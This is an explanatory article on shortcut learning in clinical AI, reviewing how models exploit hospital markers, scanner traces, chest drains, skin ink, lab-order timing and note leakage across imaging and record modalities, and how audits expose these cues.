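# Shortcut learning across modalities in clinical AI

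## What a shortcut is and how it can pass between modalities

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning model predicts the right answers from a feature that is merely correlated with them in its training data. In medicine, that feature often reflects how a hospital works, such as which scanner took an image, which ward requested it, or at what hour. Such a model can perform well at the hospital that supplied its data and fail at another. Many newer models combine several modalities, or kinds of input, such as images, free text and tables of measurements. A single fact about a patient's care can leave traces in all of them.

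When doctors suspect pneumonia in an intensive care patient who is too unstable to travel to the radiology department, a technician takes the X-ray at the bedside with a portable machine. The film differs from a standard one regardless of the state of the lungs. For a standard film, the beam passes through the chest from back to front. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* (Khan, Al-Jahdali and colleagues, 2009) explains that at the bedside the beam passes from front to back, the patient lies or sits, and the X-ray source is often 40 inches from the film instead of the ideal 72. As a result, the heart looks bigger and blood shifts towards the tops of the lungs. Tubes and wires also lie across the picture.

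The film comes with a doctor's note that includes words such as "portable", "intensive care", "ventilator" and "fever". The hospital's database adds a white-cell count, an order marked urgent and a time stamp of 3 a.m. Suppose a developer trains a model on many thousands of such records to determine whether a patient has pneumonia. The answer attached to each training record is its label.

### When a cue is a shortcut

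A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not evidence of the disease and may fail elsewhere. The appearance of an X-ray taken at the bedside with a portable scanner can become a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) point out that a network could learn that X-rays from portable scanners show pneumonia more often, and could then raise its estimate for all of them. The scanner and the disease are linked because severely ill patients are more likely both to be X-rayed at the bedside and to have pneumonia.

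Severity of illness is a confounder here, meaning a variable associated with both the input and the outcome that makes the two look more directly related than they are. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, draw this as a graph in which arrows run from the confounder to the condition the model should predict and to a second attribute, both of which affect the image. A model takes the shortcut when it recognises the second attribute (the bedside machine) and infers the condition from it. Researchers mostly use these terms informally, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) is an attempt to sort them out. It is useful to distinguish the confounder, which exists in the world, from the shortcut, which is part of how the model decides.

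The choice of a bedside machine is also a care-process variable, meaning that it describes how staff delivered care rather than the patient's body. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) lists many others, including the department, scanner model, technician, radiation dose, order priority and time between order and image. It classes age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall as patient variables.

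In an invented example of such a cue, 60% of patients with pneumonia had a bedside film, compared with 20% of patients without pneumonia. The likelihood ratio, which is the rate of a finding in sick patients divided by its rate in healthy ones, is then 3. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, a bedside film raises the probability to one in four. Whole models are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random sick case above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A model that detected only the type of machine would have an AUC of 0.70 here, counting ties as half. In a hospital where every patient gets a bedside film, the film's likelihood ratio would be 1 and the model's AUC would be 0.5.

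A likelihood ratio of 3 is evidence in the statistical sense, but the doctors sent the machine to the bed because they already knew how sick the patient was. An estimate based on that decision repeats their judgement and adds no information about the lungs.

Ordinary testing will not expose the problem, because developers usually test on records held back at random from the same collection. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests and fail under more demanding conditions. They illustrate this with a set of pictures of stars and moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are smaller, are always in the other two corners. A rule based on shape gives the right answer, but so does a rule based on position or on the number of white pixels. Because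 all three rules work on every picture in the set, developers can tell which one a model uses only by testing it on pictures that break the pattern. Geirhos and colleagues add that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

Failure under new conditions is a good sign of a shortcut, but some shortcuts still work in new settings. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) with a chest tube, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains. Because chest tubes are so common, such a model might work in many hospitals. Zech and colleagues warn that it could still miss a pneumothorax in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube. A definition based only on transfer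 would not count this as a shortcut, so the definition above also depends on whether the cue is evidence of the disease.

But the question may be about the tube itself. Khan and colleagues note that doctors often order a film just after inserting a chest tube, to check its position. The tube is the finding when the task is to judge that position, but when the task is to detect a pneumothorax, it reveals a diagnosis that somebody has already made and treated. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, an audit of medical exam questions with images, accordingly judge cues one question at a time, by whether the cue bypasses the skill that the score is meant to measure. An arrow drawn on a film can be a fair aid for a model that assists a doctor, but it spoils a test of whether the model can find the abnormality unaided.

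Similarly, the word "portable" is legitimate context for judging heart size but a shortcut when used as a reason to suspect pneumonia. Portable films are taken at the bedside with the beam entering from the front, which widens the heart's shadow because the heart lies near the front of the chest. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* lists the shorter distance from the X-ray source as another reason the shadow looks larger. Anyone judging whether the heart is too big needs to know that the film is portable and should allow for the larger shadow.

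Much of a clinical note is legitimate context, and a model that ignored it would be worse. Huang, Pareek and colleagues (2020), in *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning*, give the example of a film that suggests pneumonia. If the patient has a fever and a raised white-cell count, pneumonia is probably the right diagnosis. Without either, a similar film may reflect partial lung collapse, fluid in the lungs or even cancer. Sorting facts about the body from facts about care does not reliably separate context from shortcuts. The "portable" example shows that a fact about care can be context, and Müller and Berens treat the patient's sex, a fact about the body, as the confounder in a task of detecting fluid around the lungs.

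### Three routes across

Fusion combines modalities in one prediction. In joint fusion, developers train one model on all the inputs so that it can learn how film and note relate. In late fusion, they train a separate model for each modality and merge the predictions, such as by averaging or voting. Huang and colleagues reserve "joint" for designs in which training also adjusts the networks that extract features from the raw inputs, and call the other single-model designs "early fusion". Both approaches are attractive because different modalities should supply complementary evidence. A cross-modal shortcut undermines this because its cue is available in more than one modality or enters one modality through another. Such a shortcut can arise through a common cause, through one modality carrying information from another, or through training.

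In the bedside film, the traces in different modalities have a common cause. The decision to bring the machine to the patient changes the geometry of the image and also puts "portable" in the note and "urgent" in the order. None of these traces causes the others, so correcting one doesn't remove the rest. The heart would still look enlarged in the image if "portable" were deleted from every note, for example. A late-fusion rule that treats the image score and the note score as independent will therefore count the use of the portable machine twice. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) make the general point in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* that images and reports may share regularities specific to their source, which can amplify the shortcut problem.

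Carriage is more literal, because hospital systems print text directly onto films. Zech and colleagues found that the emergency department's films at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York bore distinctive text marking the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text, may read this lettering, while a plain image classifier can use it just by learning its shape. So a developer can remove "portable" from the notes and still give it to the model in a corner of the film. Cropping the corner would remove the lettering but not the geometry.

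Text can also reach an image model through its labels. Few hospitals have the staff to label tens of thousands of films by hand, so researchers often have software extract the labels from radiologists' reports. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports manually, trained a program on them and had it label the rest. The program marked a film as positive when the radiologist explicitly raised the diagnosis as a possibility. If radiologists raise pneumonia more readily when they know the patient is in intensive care, the labels will reflect that habit, and a model that never receives any text will learn to connect the look of a bedside film with pneumonia. The same program would also label the test films, so the error would raise the model's test score. Information can also pass from image to text when a doctor writes the note after seeing the film and includes the finding.

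A shortcut can also pass less obviously from reports to images during training. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (2020) presents ConVIRT, a method that uses reports to train an image encoder without any labels. An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called its representation. ConVIRT uses one encoder for films and one for reports, and training adjusts them so that a film's representation agrees more with that of its own report than with those of reports drawn at random. If reports on bedside films tend to include the word "portable", the image encoder can match pairs better by detecting the visual features of bedside films. A hospital may later use that encoder on films alone, and its representations will still include those features.

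Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) explain the reason formally, for everyday photographs and captions, in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. Let *x* be the image, *y* the caption and *z* the encoder's representation of the image, and let the mutual information *I*(*a*; *b*) be how much knowing *a* tells us about *b*. The representation is sufficient for the caption when *I*(*z*; *y*) = *I*(*x*; *y*), meaning it keeps everything the image and caption share. It is minimally sufficient when it also retains the least information about the image of any sufficient representation. Contrastive training pushes towards this minimum because the caption is the only guidance about the image. If someone adds the same meaningless identifier to an image and its caption, the identifier counts towards *I*(*x*; *y*), so a sufficient representation has to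 keep it. In a hospital archive, the word "portable" can act as this shared identifier.

By the same reasoning, training on reports could also help, because a minimal representation can drop whatever the text never mentions. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, hypothesized that a model trained to align films with reports might ignore visual features with no "text anchor". One candidate is a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, which radiologists have little reason to write about. Learning from reports could thus remove some cues and entrench others, depending on what radiologists write down.

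### Crossing cues and dominant text

The term "shortcut learning" is also often used for a different fault, in which a model gives too much weight to one modality. *UniMod* (2026) uses it this way for a glaucoma model that receives a photograph of the retina and a clinical note. If the note contains the words "suspected glaucoma", the model can do well on the text alone, and its image encoder becomes "lazy" and never learns the visual signs of the disease. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) examine a related fault in *MC-CXR*, a set of test cases for chest X-ray models. A note may be out of date, belong to another patient or come from a faulty draft, and a model that read the X-ray correctly on its own may change its answer to match the note. They observe that ignoring all notes would not solve the problem, because the model would be stable but would get no benefit from reliable notes.

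A model can rely too heavily on text even when the image contains no shortcut cue. A cue present in both the image and the note can mislead even a model that weighs the two evenly. For example, the X-ray and the note may both contain signs that a portable machine was used at the bedside, and their agreement looks like corroboration. A model can have both faults, but altering the note may reveal only the first. If an auditor substitutes a false note, a text-dominated model changes its answer. If the auditor removes the note from a model that relies on signs of the portable machine, the pneumonia estimate may barely change, because the image still contains them. The auditor may then wrongly conclude that the model bases its estimate on the lungs rather than on the geometry of a portable X-ray.

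This leaves two questions about models that combine modalities. The first is whether combining modalities strengthens or weakens the influence of such cues, since a second modality may repeat the cue or may add real evidence of disease that makes the cue less useful. The second is which audits can detect a cue that passes from one modality to another, since removing it from either input alone may leave the prediction unchanged.

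## Case evidence from images: scanners, hospital markers and medical devices

Much of the evidence that medical models use shortcuts comes from networks that receive only an image. Researchers typically take a trained network, or train one to a published design, then change the images or the patient mix to see what its predictions depend on. Any cue such a network uses is also available to a model that receives the same image along with notes and records.

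### Recognising the hospital

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai, and a network of Indiana hospitals. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's liberal labelling may account for some of that gap. The patients also differed, since most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines on the wards and all the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients.

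A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH films together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those two hospitals and 0.815 on films from Indiana. But it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. AUC measures how often a network ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, across all possible pairs. If the test films had the same pneumonia rates as the full collections, about 73% of the pairs in the mixture consisted of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. A network that can tell the hospitals apart can rank those pairs correctly without using any signs of disease in the lungs, which raises its AUC on the mixture. Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that ignored the films and gave every patient their hospital's average pneumonia rate, and it reached an AUC of 0.861.

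Telling the hospitals apart turned out to be easy. A second network, trained only to name the source of a film, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One giveaway was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the field to mark the side of the body. Covering the token would probably not have been enough. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. (Each region in the network's last layer also draws on pixels around it, so the signs may be less evenly spread than this suggests.)

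Training at a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network made no errors on 6,254 test films when separating portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with the colours inverted, so that air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand. Badgeley and colleagues later found that networks could also recognise the scanner in hip radiographs.

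To test whether a network that can recognise a hospital also uses that ability to predict disease, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
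|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on, but this improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to make predictions, because the researchers deliberately varied only this relationship. The evidence that this harmed performance elsewhere is weaker. Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise (the 95% interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730). And with the natural mix of patients, the network trained on both hospitals did no worse in Indiana than networks trained on one (0.815, against 0.725 for the NIH and 0.756 for Mount Sinai). With that mix, the main harm was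 that the test score made the network look much better than it was.

### COVID-19 films from two sources

At Mount Sinai and the NIH, the hospital was a strong but imperfect clue to the label. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained models on collections in which an image's source predicted its label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical collection of this kind. Volunteers had gathered its 408 positive films from websites and figures in scientific papers, while its negative films came from the NIH archive of 112,120 films. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering or cropping, therefore separated positive from negative cases without error.

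DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on this collection and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish collection also did well on their own held-out films and badly on the other collection, even though the Spanish positive and negative films came from the same region and were published by the same research team. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, in different years, and the networks apparently relied on the resulting differences.

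A drop like this can have causes other than shortcut learning. Films printed in journals probably show clearer signs of disease than films from everyone who tested positive, so the two collections might have involved different tasks. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish films, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained. Simpler networks did not transfer any better.

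To find the cues the network used, the researchers first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often side markers, image edges and shoulders. The researchers then tested these cues by editing films. Swapping the side markers between one positive and one negative film raised the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold for the negative film and lowered them by a factor of nearly 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive film's score as far, and only four raised the negative film's score as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive films, raised the odds about 700-fold.

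The networks also had access to real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate pair of image-generating networks to redraw negative films as positive and positive films as negative. The redrawn films had altered side markers and borders, but also cloudier or clearer lungs, which is what a radiologist would look for.

DeGrave and colleagues argue against crediting the performance that survived in the new hospitals to those real signs, because some shortcuts work there too. The difference in patient positioning appeared in both collections, and networks trained to detect a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam also worked on films from elsewhere. If COVID-19 patients in both places are more often men, or more often have their films taken from the front, a network can use that shortcut to score better on both the internal and external test sets. DeGrave and colleagues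 conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease, though they did not measure that share directly.

The task looks harder when all the films come from one institution, and even then performance may not be stable. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 network on films from 9,860 patients. Its AUC was 0.76 at first, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution almost a year later.

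### Two machines of the same model

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can avoid these problems by pooling data only from identical equipment. They studied photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that fires laser pulses into tissue and records the sound waves that come back. It can map blood oxygen without an injection or an incision. Their images, taken on two machines of the same model, showed the calves of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs.

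Both machines left traces in their images. One had broken sensors that caused streaks, as well as ring-shaped noise, and some sensors in the other responded slightly too early. Bender and colleagues corrected for these faults in five steps, which removed much of the visible difference, but a network could still identify the machine with an AUC of 1.0. From a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, it reached an AUC of 0.98 with all six wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

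They then trained networks to detect the disease while varying how strongly machine and disease were correlated. They measured this with the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 when machine and disease are uncorrelated and 1 or −1 when the machine perfectly predicts the disease. If each machine has the same number of patients and half of all patients are sick, a phi of 0.5 means that 75% of the patients on one machine are sick and 25% on the other.

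At that strength, a network tended to classify patients imaged on one machine as sick and those imaged on the other as healthy. It scored well on test patients with the same imbalance, but did steadily worse as the imbalance shrank or reversed. At the extreme, its predictions depended only on the machine. The bias was already evident at a phi of 0.25, which in the same example means 62.5% sick on one machine and 37.5% on the other. A small study could have such an imbalance by chance, or because one clinic treats sicker patients.

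When Bender and colleagues balanced the training data so that phi was 0, the networks treated the two machines about equally. The machine was still easy to recognise, and the networks' early layers still encoded it, but it no longer helped to predict the label. Detectability is how well a model can recover an attribute from the input, and utility is how much the attribute helps to predict the label. The five corrections were meant to reduce detectability and were not enough. Balancing removed utility, but it required discarding some patients.

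The disease was also hard to detect, with an AUC of about 0.77, while the machine could be identified perfectly, which probably made a shortcut more likely. The same imbalance might do less damage where the disease is obvious or the machine's traces are faint. The two machines were also different versions of the same machine model, one with the European CE mark and one without, so images from identical machines might differ less. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a shortcut through the patient's sex in the same kind of imaging. In the 2026 data, the images depended more on the machine than on sex.

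### Drains, ink and rulers

Other cues are objects that staff put on or into the patient. The best-known example is the chest drain, which a model can use as a stand-in for pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured its effect in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, using a network that Zech had trained on the NIH archive to reproduce a well-known chest X-ray model. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not.

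Four in five pneumothorax cases had a chest drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When it flagged an X-ray, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without. The network therefore did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, because untreated pneumothorax can kill, while one with a drain in place is usually under control.

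An AUC of 0.77 is well above chance, so the network had learned something besides the drain. The drain may also not explain the whole gap, because the comparison is between different patients, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that the labels were more reliable for films with drains. Adding a drain to a film, or erasing one, would isolate its effect better.

Metal hardware had a similar effect in a collection of limb and joint X-rays, where the AUC was 0.98 for films with hardware and 0.91 overall. But the task was to tell normal films from abnormal ones, and hardware counted as abnormal, so recognising it was a valid way to identify an abnormal film.

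The archive had no field for drains, so someone had to look for them in the films. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search that grouped the pneumothorax films by the network's internal representation of them. In the group with few errors, 84% of films had a drain, compared with 17% in the group with many. The same method revealed little of interest in the limb films. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on finding such subgroups when records are incomplete, notes that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the metadata available to developers.

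Researchers have run a cleaner experiment on skin lesions, changing the object in the image while keeping the patient the same. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a melanoma network approved for sale in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 benign moles) before and after inking the skin.

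Ink lowered the network's specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%. False alarms rose from 17 to 58 of the 107 moles. The network caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 because ink raised the scores of benign and malignant lesions together, which left much of their ranking intact while pushing many moles over the threshold for an alarm.

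Cropping the inked pictures to the lesion raised specificity to 97.2%, higher than in the pictures that never had ink. Cropping must therefore have done more than remove the ink, perhaps by also removing other misleading features around the lesion. The researchers suggested that ink may have been more common around melanomas in the network's training images.

In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with the scale bars that many skin cameras print on their pictures. They digitally added bars from six sets to images of the same 130 lesions. Specificity was 87.9% with no bar. Four of the bars reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network flagged every benign mole as melanoma. Two bars also significantly reduced the AUC, one of them to 0.520, which is close to chance.

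The rulers and ink clearly changed the network's output while the lesion stayed the same. It is less certain that the network had learned to associate them with melanoma, because an unfamiliar object can also change a network's output. Not every ruler had a significant effect, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone may not explain the changes. Settling the question would require counting the rulers and ink markings in the training images.

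### Covering the organ

The tests above each start from a suspected shortcut, such as a marker, a machine or a drain. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used a method that doesn't require one. They covered the part of the image that a doctor would examine and checked whether a network could still make the diagnosis. For chest X-rays, they used 93,203 films from PadChest, the Spanish archive that also supplied DeGrave's negative cases, and tested five conditions. They trained separate networks on full films, films without the lungs and films showing only the lungs. For both kinds of masked film, the mask followed either the exact outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them.

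Networks trained and tested on films with the whole rectangle blacked out, leaving only the margins, still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the beam direction reached 0.60, so the margins held predictive information beyond those three variables. For all five conditions, networks trained on full films also did better on films with the lungs removed than on films showing only the lungs.

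That last comparison needs care because keeping only the exact outline of the lungs removes the heart, which must be visible to judge its size, and may remove the rim where fluid collects. Results improved considerably when the visible area grew to a rectangle. A network trained on whole films may also perform worse on films with blacked-out areas because its training films had none. Networks trained on covered films avoid this second problem, so they are the better evidence.

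A radiology resident with five years' experience also read the films without lungs and found two of the 35 instances of the five conditions. One was an enlarged heart in a film where the heart was still visible. The networks were therefore mostly using something in those films that a doctor would not recognise as disease. In some full films, a possible shortcut was visible. For example, a map of influential regions showed a network using a pacemaker, as well as the heart itself, to decide that the heart was enlarged.

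Sourget and colleagues then did the same with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from the Chákṣu collection. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and especially at how much of the disc is taken up by its central hollow, the cup. The networks also seemed to rely on the disc. With the disc covered, the AUC was 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask. With only the disc visible, it was 0.78, higher than the 0.68 for full photographs.

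But the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma, and the researchers suspected that the networks were using it. They enlarged the mask for one group of photographs at a time. When they enlarged it for the glaucoma photographs, the network trained on discs alone reached an AUC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. It was apparently responding to the size of the visible patch. The test changes the mask rather than the disc, so it is indirect evidence about how the network classifies an ordinary photograph. Neither the original scores nor a map highlighting the disc would have raised the suspicion, because the cue is where a doctor would look. Disc size also varies between populations, so a network that relies on it could do worse for groups with few patients in the training data.

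### How far these cases go

The experiments that changed only a marker, an ink line or the division of patients between hospitals show that some image networks use such cues. They give little indication of how often networks in clinics do so, because researchers tend to examine models they already suspect, and DeGrave and colleagues assembled their data in a way they describe as close to the worst case. The two skin studies tested market-approved software, which makes their results harder to dismiss, but both used the same 130 lesions. Some results are reassuring. The single-hospital pneumonia networks did not do significantly worse in Indiana, and the photoacoustic networks showed no major bias once the data were balanced. Estimating how common the fault is would require running the same tests on a representative sample of models in use.

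These networks received only images, whereas doctors usually have other information too. The resident in the masking study repeatedly lacked the direction of the beam, and commented on one film that the diagnosis would depend heavily on it. Sourget and colleagues suggest that a model with more clinical information might rely less on cues such as pacemakers, but add that nobody yet knew whether the extra modalities would introduce new shortcuts.

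## Case evidence from records and notes: timing, missing tests and note metadata

Hospital records contain similar cues, since most entries exist only because somebody decided to examine, test or treat the patient. A blood test has a result, which describes the patient's body, and an order time, which describes what the staff did. Either can help predict what happens to the patient.

### Laboratory orders in Boston

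Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared the timing of laboratory tests with their results as predictors for 272 types of test. They used the records of 669,452 patients, almost everyone treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year, to predict whether each patient would be alive three years after that year ended.

For each patient and type of test, the researchers picked one order at random, along with the previous order of the same test if there was one. One set of models used the results (the measured values and any high or low flags). Another used the timing (the hour and weekday of each order and the interval between the two). All the models included age, sex and race, and allowed for curved relationships, since both very low and very high white-cell counts are associated with lower survival.

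Agniel and colleagues built these paired models for 210 tests. For 174 of them, the result or its timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone, and for 118 of the 174 (68%), timing was the better predictor. Timing did better for creatinine, glucose and the white-cell count, while the result did better for lactate, haemoglobin and troponin, a marker of heart damage. For 127 of the 210 tests, a model using both the result and its timing predicted better than either alone.

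Of patients with a normal white-cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. Patients with an abnormal count at 4 p.m. did better, with 93.0% surviving after a low count and 91.4% after a high one. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Survival was lower than in the 4 a.m. group, at 78.9%, among patients who had a normal count less than a day after their previous test.

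Whether a test was ordered at all was also associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

The 68% figure depends partly on having two orders to compare. When the models had only one order per patient, the best single predictor was the result or its flag for 126 of 248 tests and the hour or weekday for 118. With two orders, a result was best for 68 of 210 tests and a timing variable for 130, including 76 for which the best predictor was the interval between orders.

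Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models. A realistic model would also include diagnoses, drugs and many tests, so timing might add less. Some laboratory values also vary naturally over the day, and whether the patient was an inpatient explained part of the link between the hour of a test and survival. The study is strong evidence that timing carries information about survival, but it did not examine whether any model in clinical use relies on it.

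Researchers can also mistake a hospital's routine for biology. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced it at least partly to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

### Missing tests and local habits

If doctors order tests when they are worried, a missing test result suggests that they were not worried. Researchers call this informative missingness. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured it in 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients whom anaesthetists had rated as severely ill (class 4 on a standard health scale) had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as patients rated healthy (class 1). Researchers who exclude patients with sparse records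 will therefore select a sicker group.

A model can easily detect missing values in a table. Developers often fill them with a placeholder, and Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* that missing temperatures were highly detectable because a negative number replaced them. Estimating the missing values may not hide the gaps either. The model in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* received such estimates, but its developers acknowledge that it could still partly recover which tests doctors had ordered.

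These patterns are unreliable across hospitals with different habits. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model may learn to recognise the tests in one hospital's sepsis protocol instead of the biology of the disease, and then do worse where the protocol is different.

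Models can predict well from staff activity and administrative data alone. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays whose models used only these two sources. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, they came close to published results for models that used the full record.

### Leakage and shortcuts

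Leakage occurs when a model is trained or tested with information that would not be available at the time of the prediction. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting leakage, gives the examples of a later laboratory measurement and a billing code that follows from the diagnosis. A shortcut uses information that is available at the time of the prediction but unstable, such as a local ordering habit.

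Leakage is common in research on MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. A review by Ramadan and colleagues, cited in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), examined 92 studies that used MIMIC to predict an outcome of the current hospital stay. In 37 of them (40.2%), the inputs included diagnosis codes that staff finalised only after discharge. In MIMIC-IV, a recent version, these codes have no time stamps, so developers cannot check when they became available.

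Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, excluded the codes for this reason. They also found a leak in an earlier version of their model, which was meant to predict death from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Its inputs included the total length of stay, which is unknown until the stay ends. Longer stays were associated with death, so they removed the variable and replaced their earlier results.

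Developers can prevent leakage by rebuilding the record exactly as it stood at the time of the prediction, but this won't reveal shortcuts. For example, if a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, a model may legitimately use that order at one o'clock, though its alarm will then give the doctor little new information. Testing at another hospital may reveal a shortcut that doesn't work there, but miss a leak if that hospital's records contain the same codes, entered after the fact.

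An early sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of record systems, had an AUC of 0.62 across all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, according to figures that Yang and colleagues cite. The AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when researchers excluded predictions made after the first evidence that staff were planning treatment. Yang and colleagues caution that such exclusions also change the mix of patients and the time left before the outcome, so the difference does not measure exactly how much the model's performance depended on doctors' decisions. An updated version's AUC range fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 when researchers stopped the evaluation at the first relevant order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

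### What notes reveal

Notes can leak the diagnosis in the same way, because staff write some of them after they know it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* compared AI systems that received a patient's complete record with systems that received it step by step, judging both on decisions at earlier points in the patient's care. Claims that the evidence at that point did not support made up 1,622 of 5,700 tagged failures (28%) with complete records and 627 of 4,321 (15%) with stepwise records.

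Time stamps don't always keep later information out of a model's input. *TWICE* (2026), a model that simulates the course of intensive-care patients, receives the type of each note but not its text. For 10.15% of notes, the recorded time was earlier than the time the note was created. Correcting these times barely changed the average AUC of a simpler comparison model, from 0.8444 to 0.8434. The effect could be larger for a model that reads the text, since a wrongly timed note could reveal a diagnosis.

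Even a correctly timed note can contain a decision that staff have not yet carried out. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that plans to send a patient home often appear in progress notes before the formal discharge. Removing discharge summaries and obvious phrases leaves these hints in place. The paper treats them as leakage, but if the note was already in the record, they better fit the definition of a shortcut. They also depend on documentation practices, which vary between clinicians and institutions (*Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, 2026).

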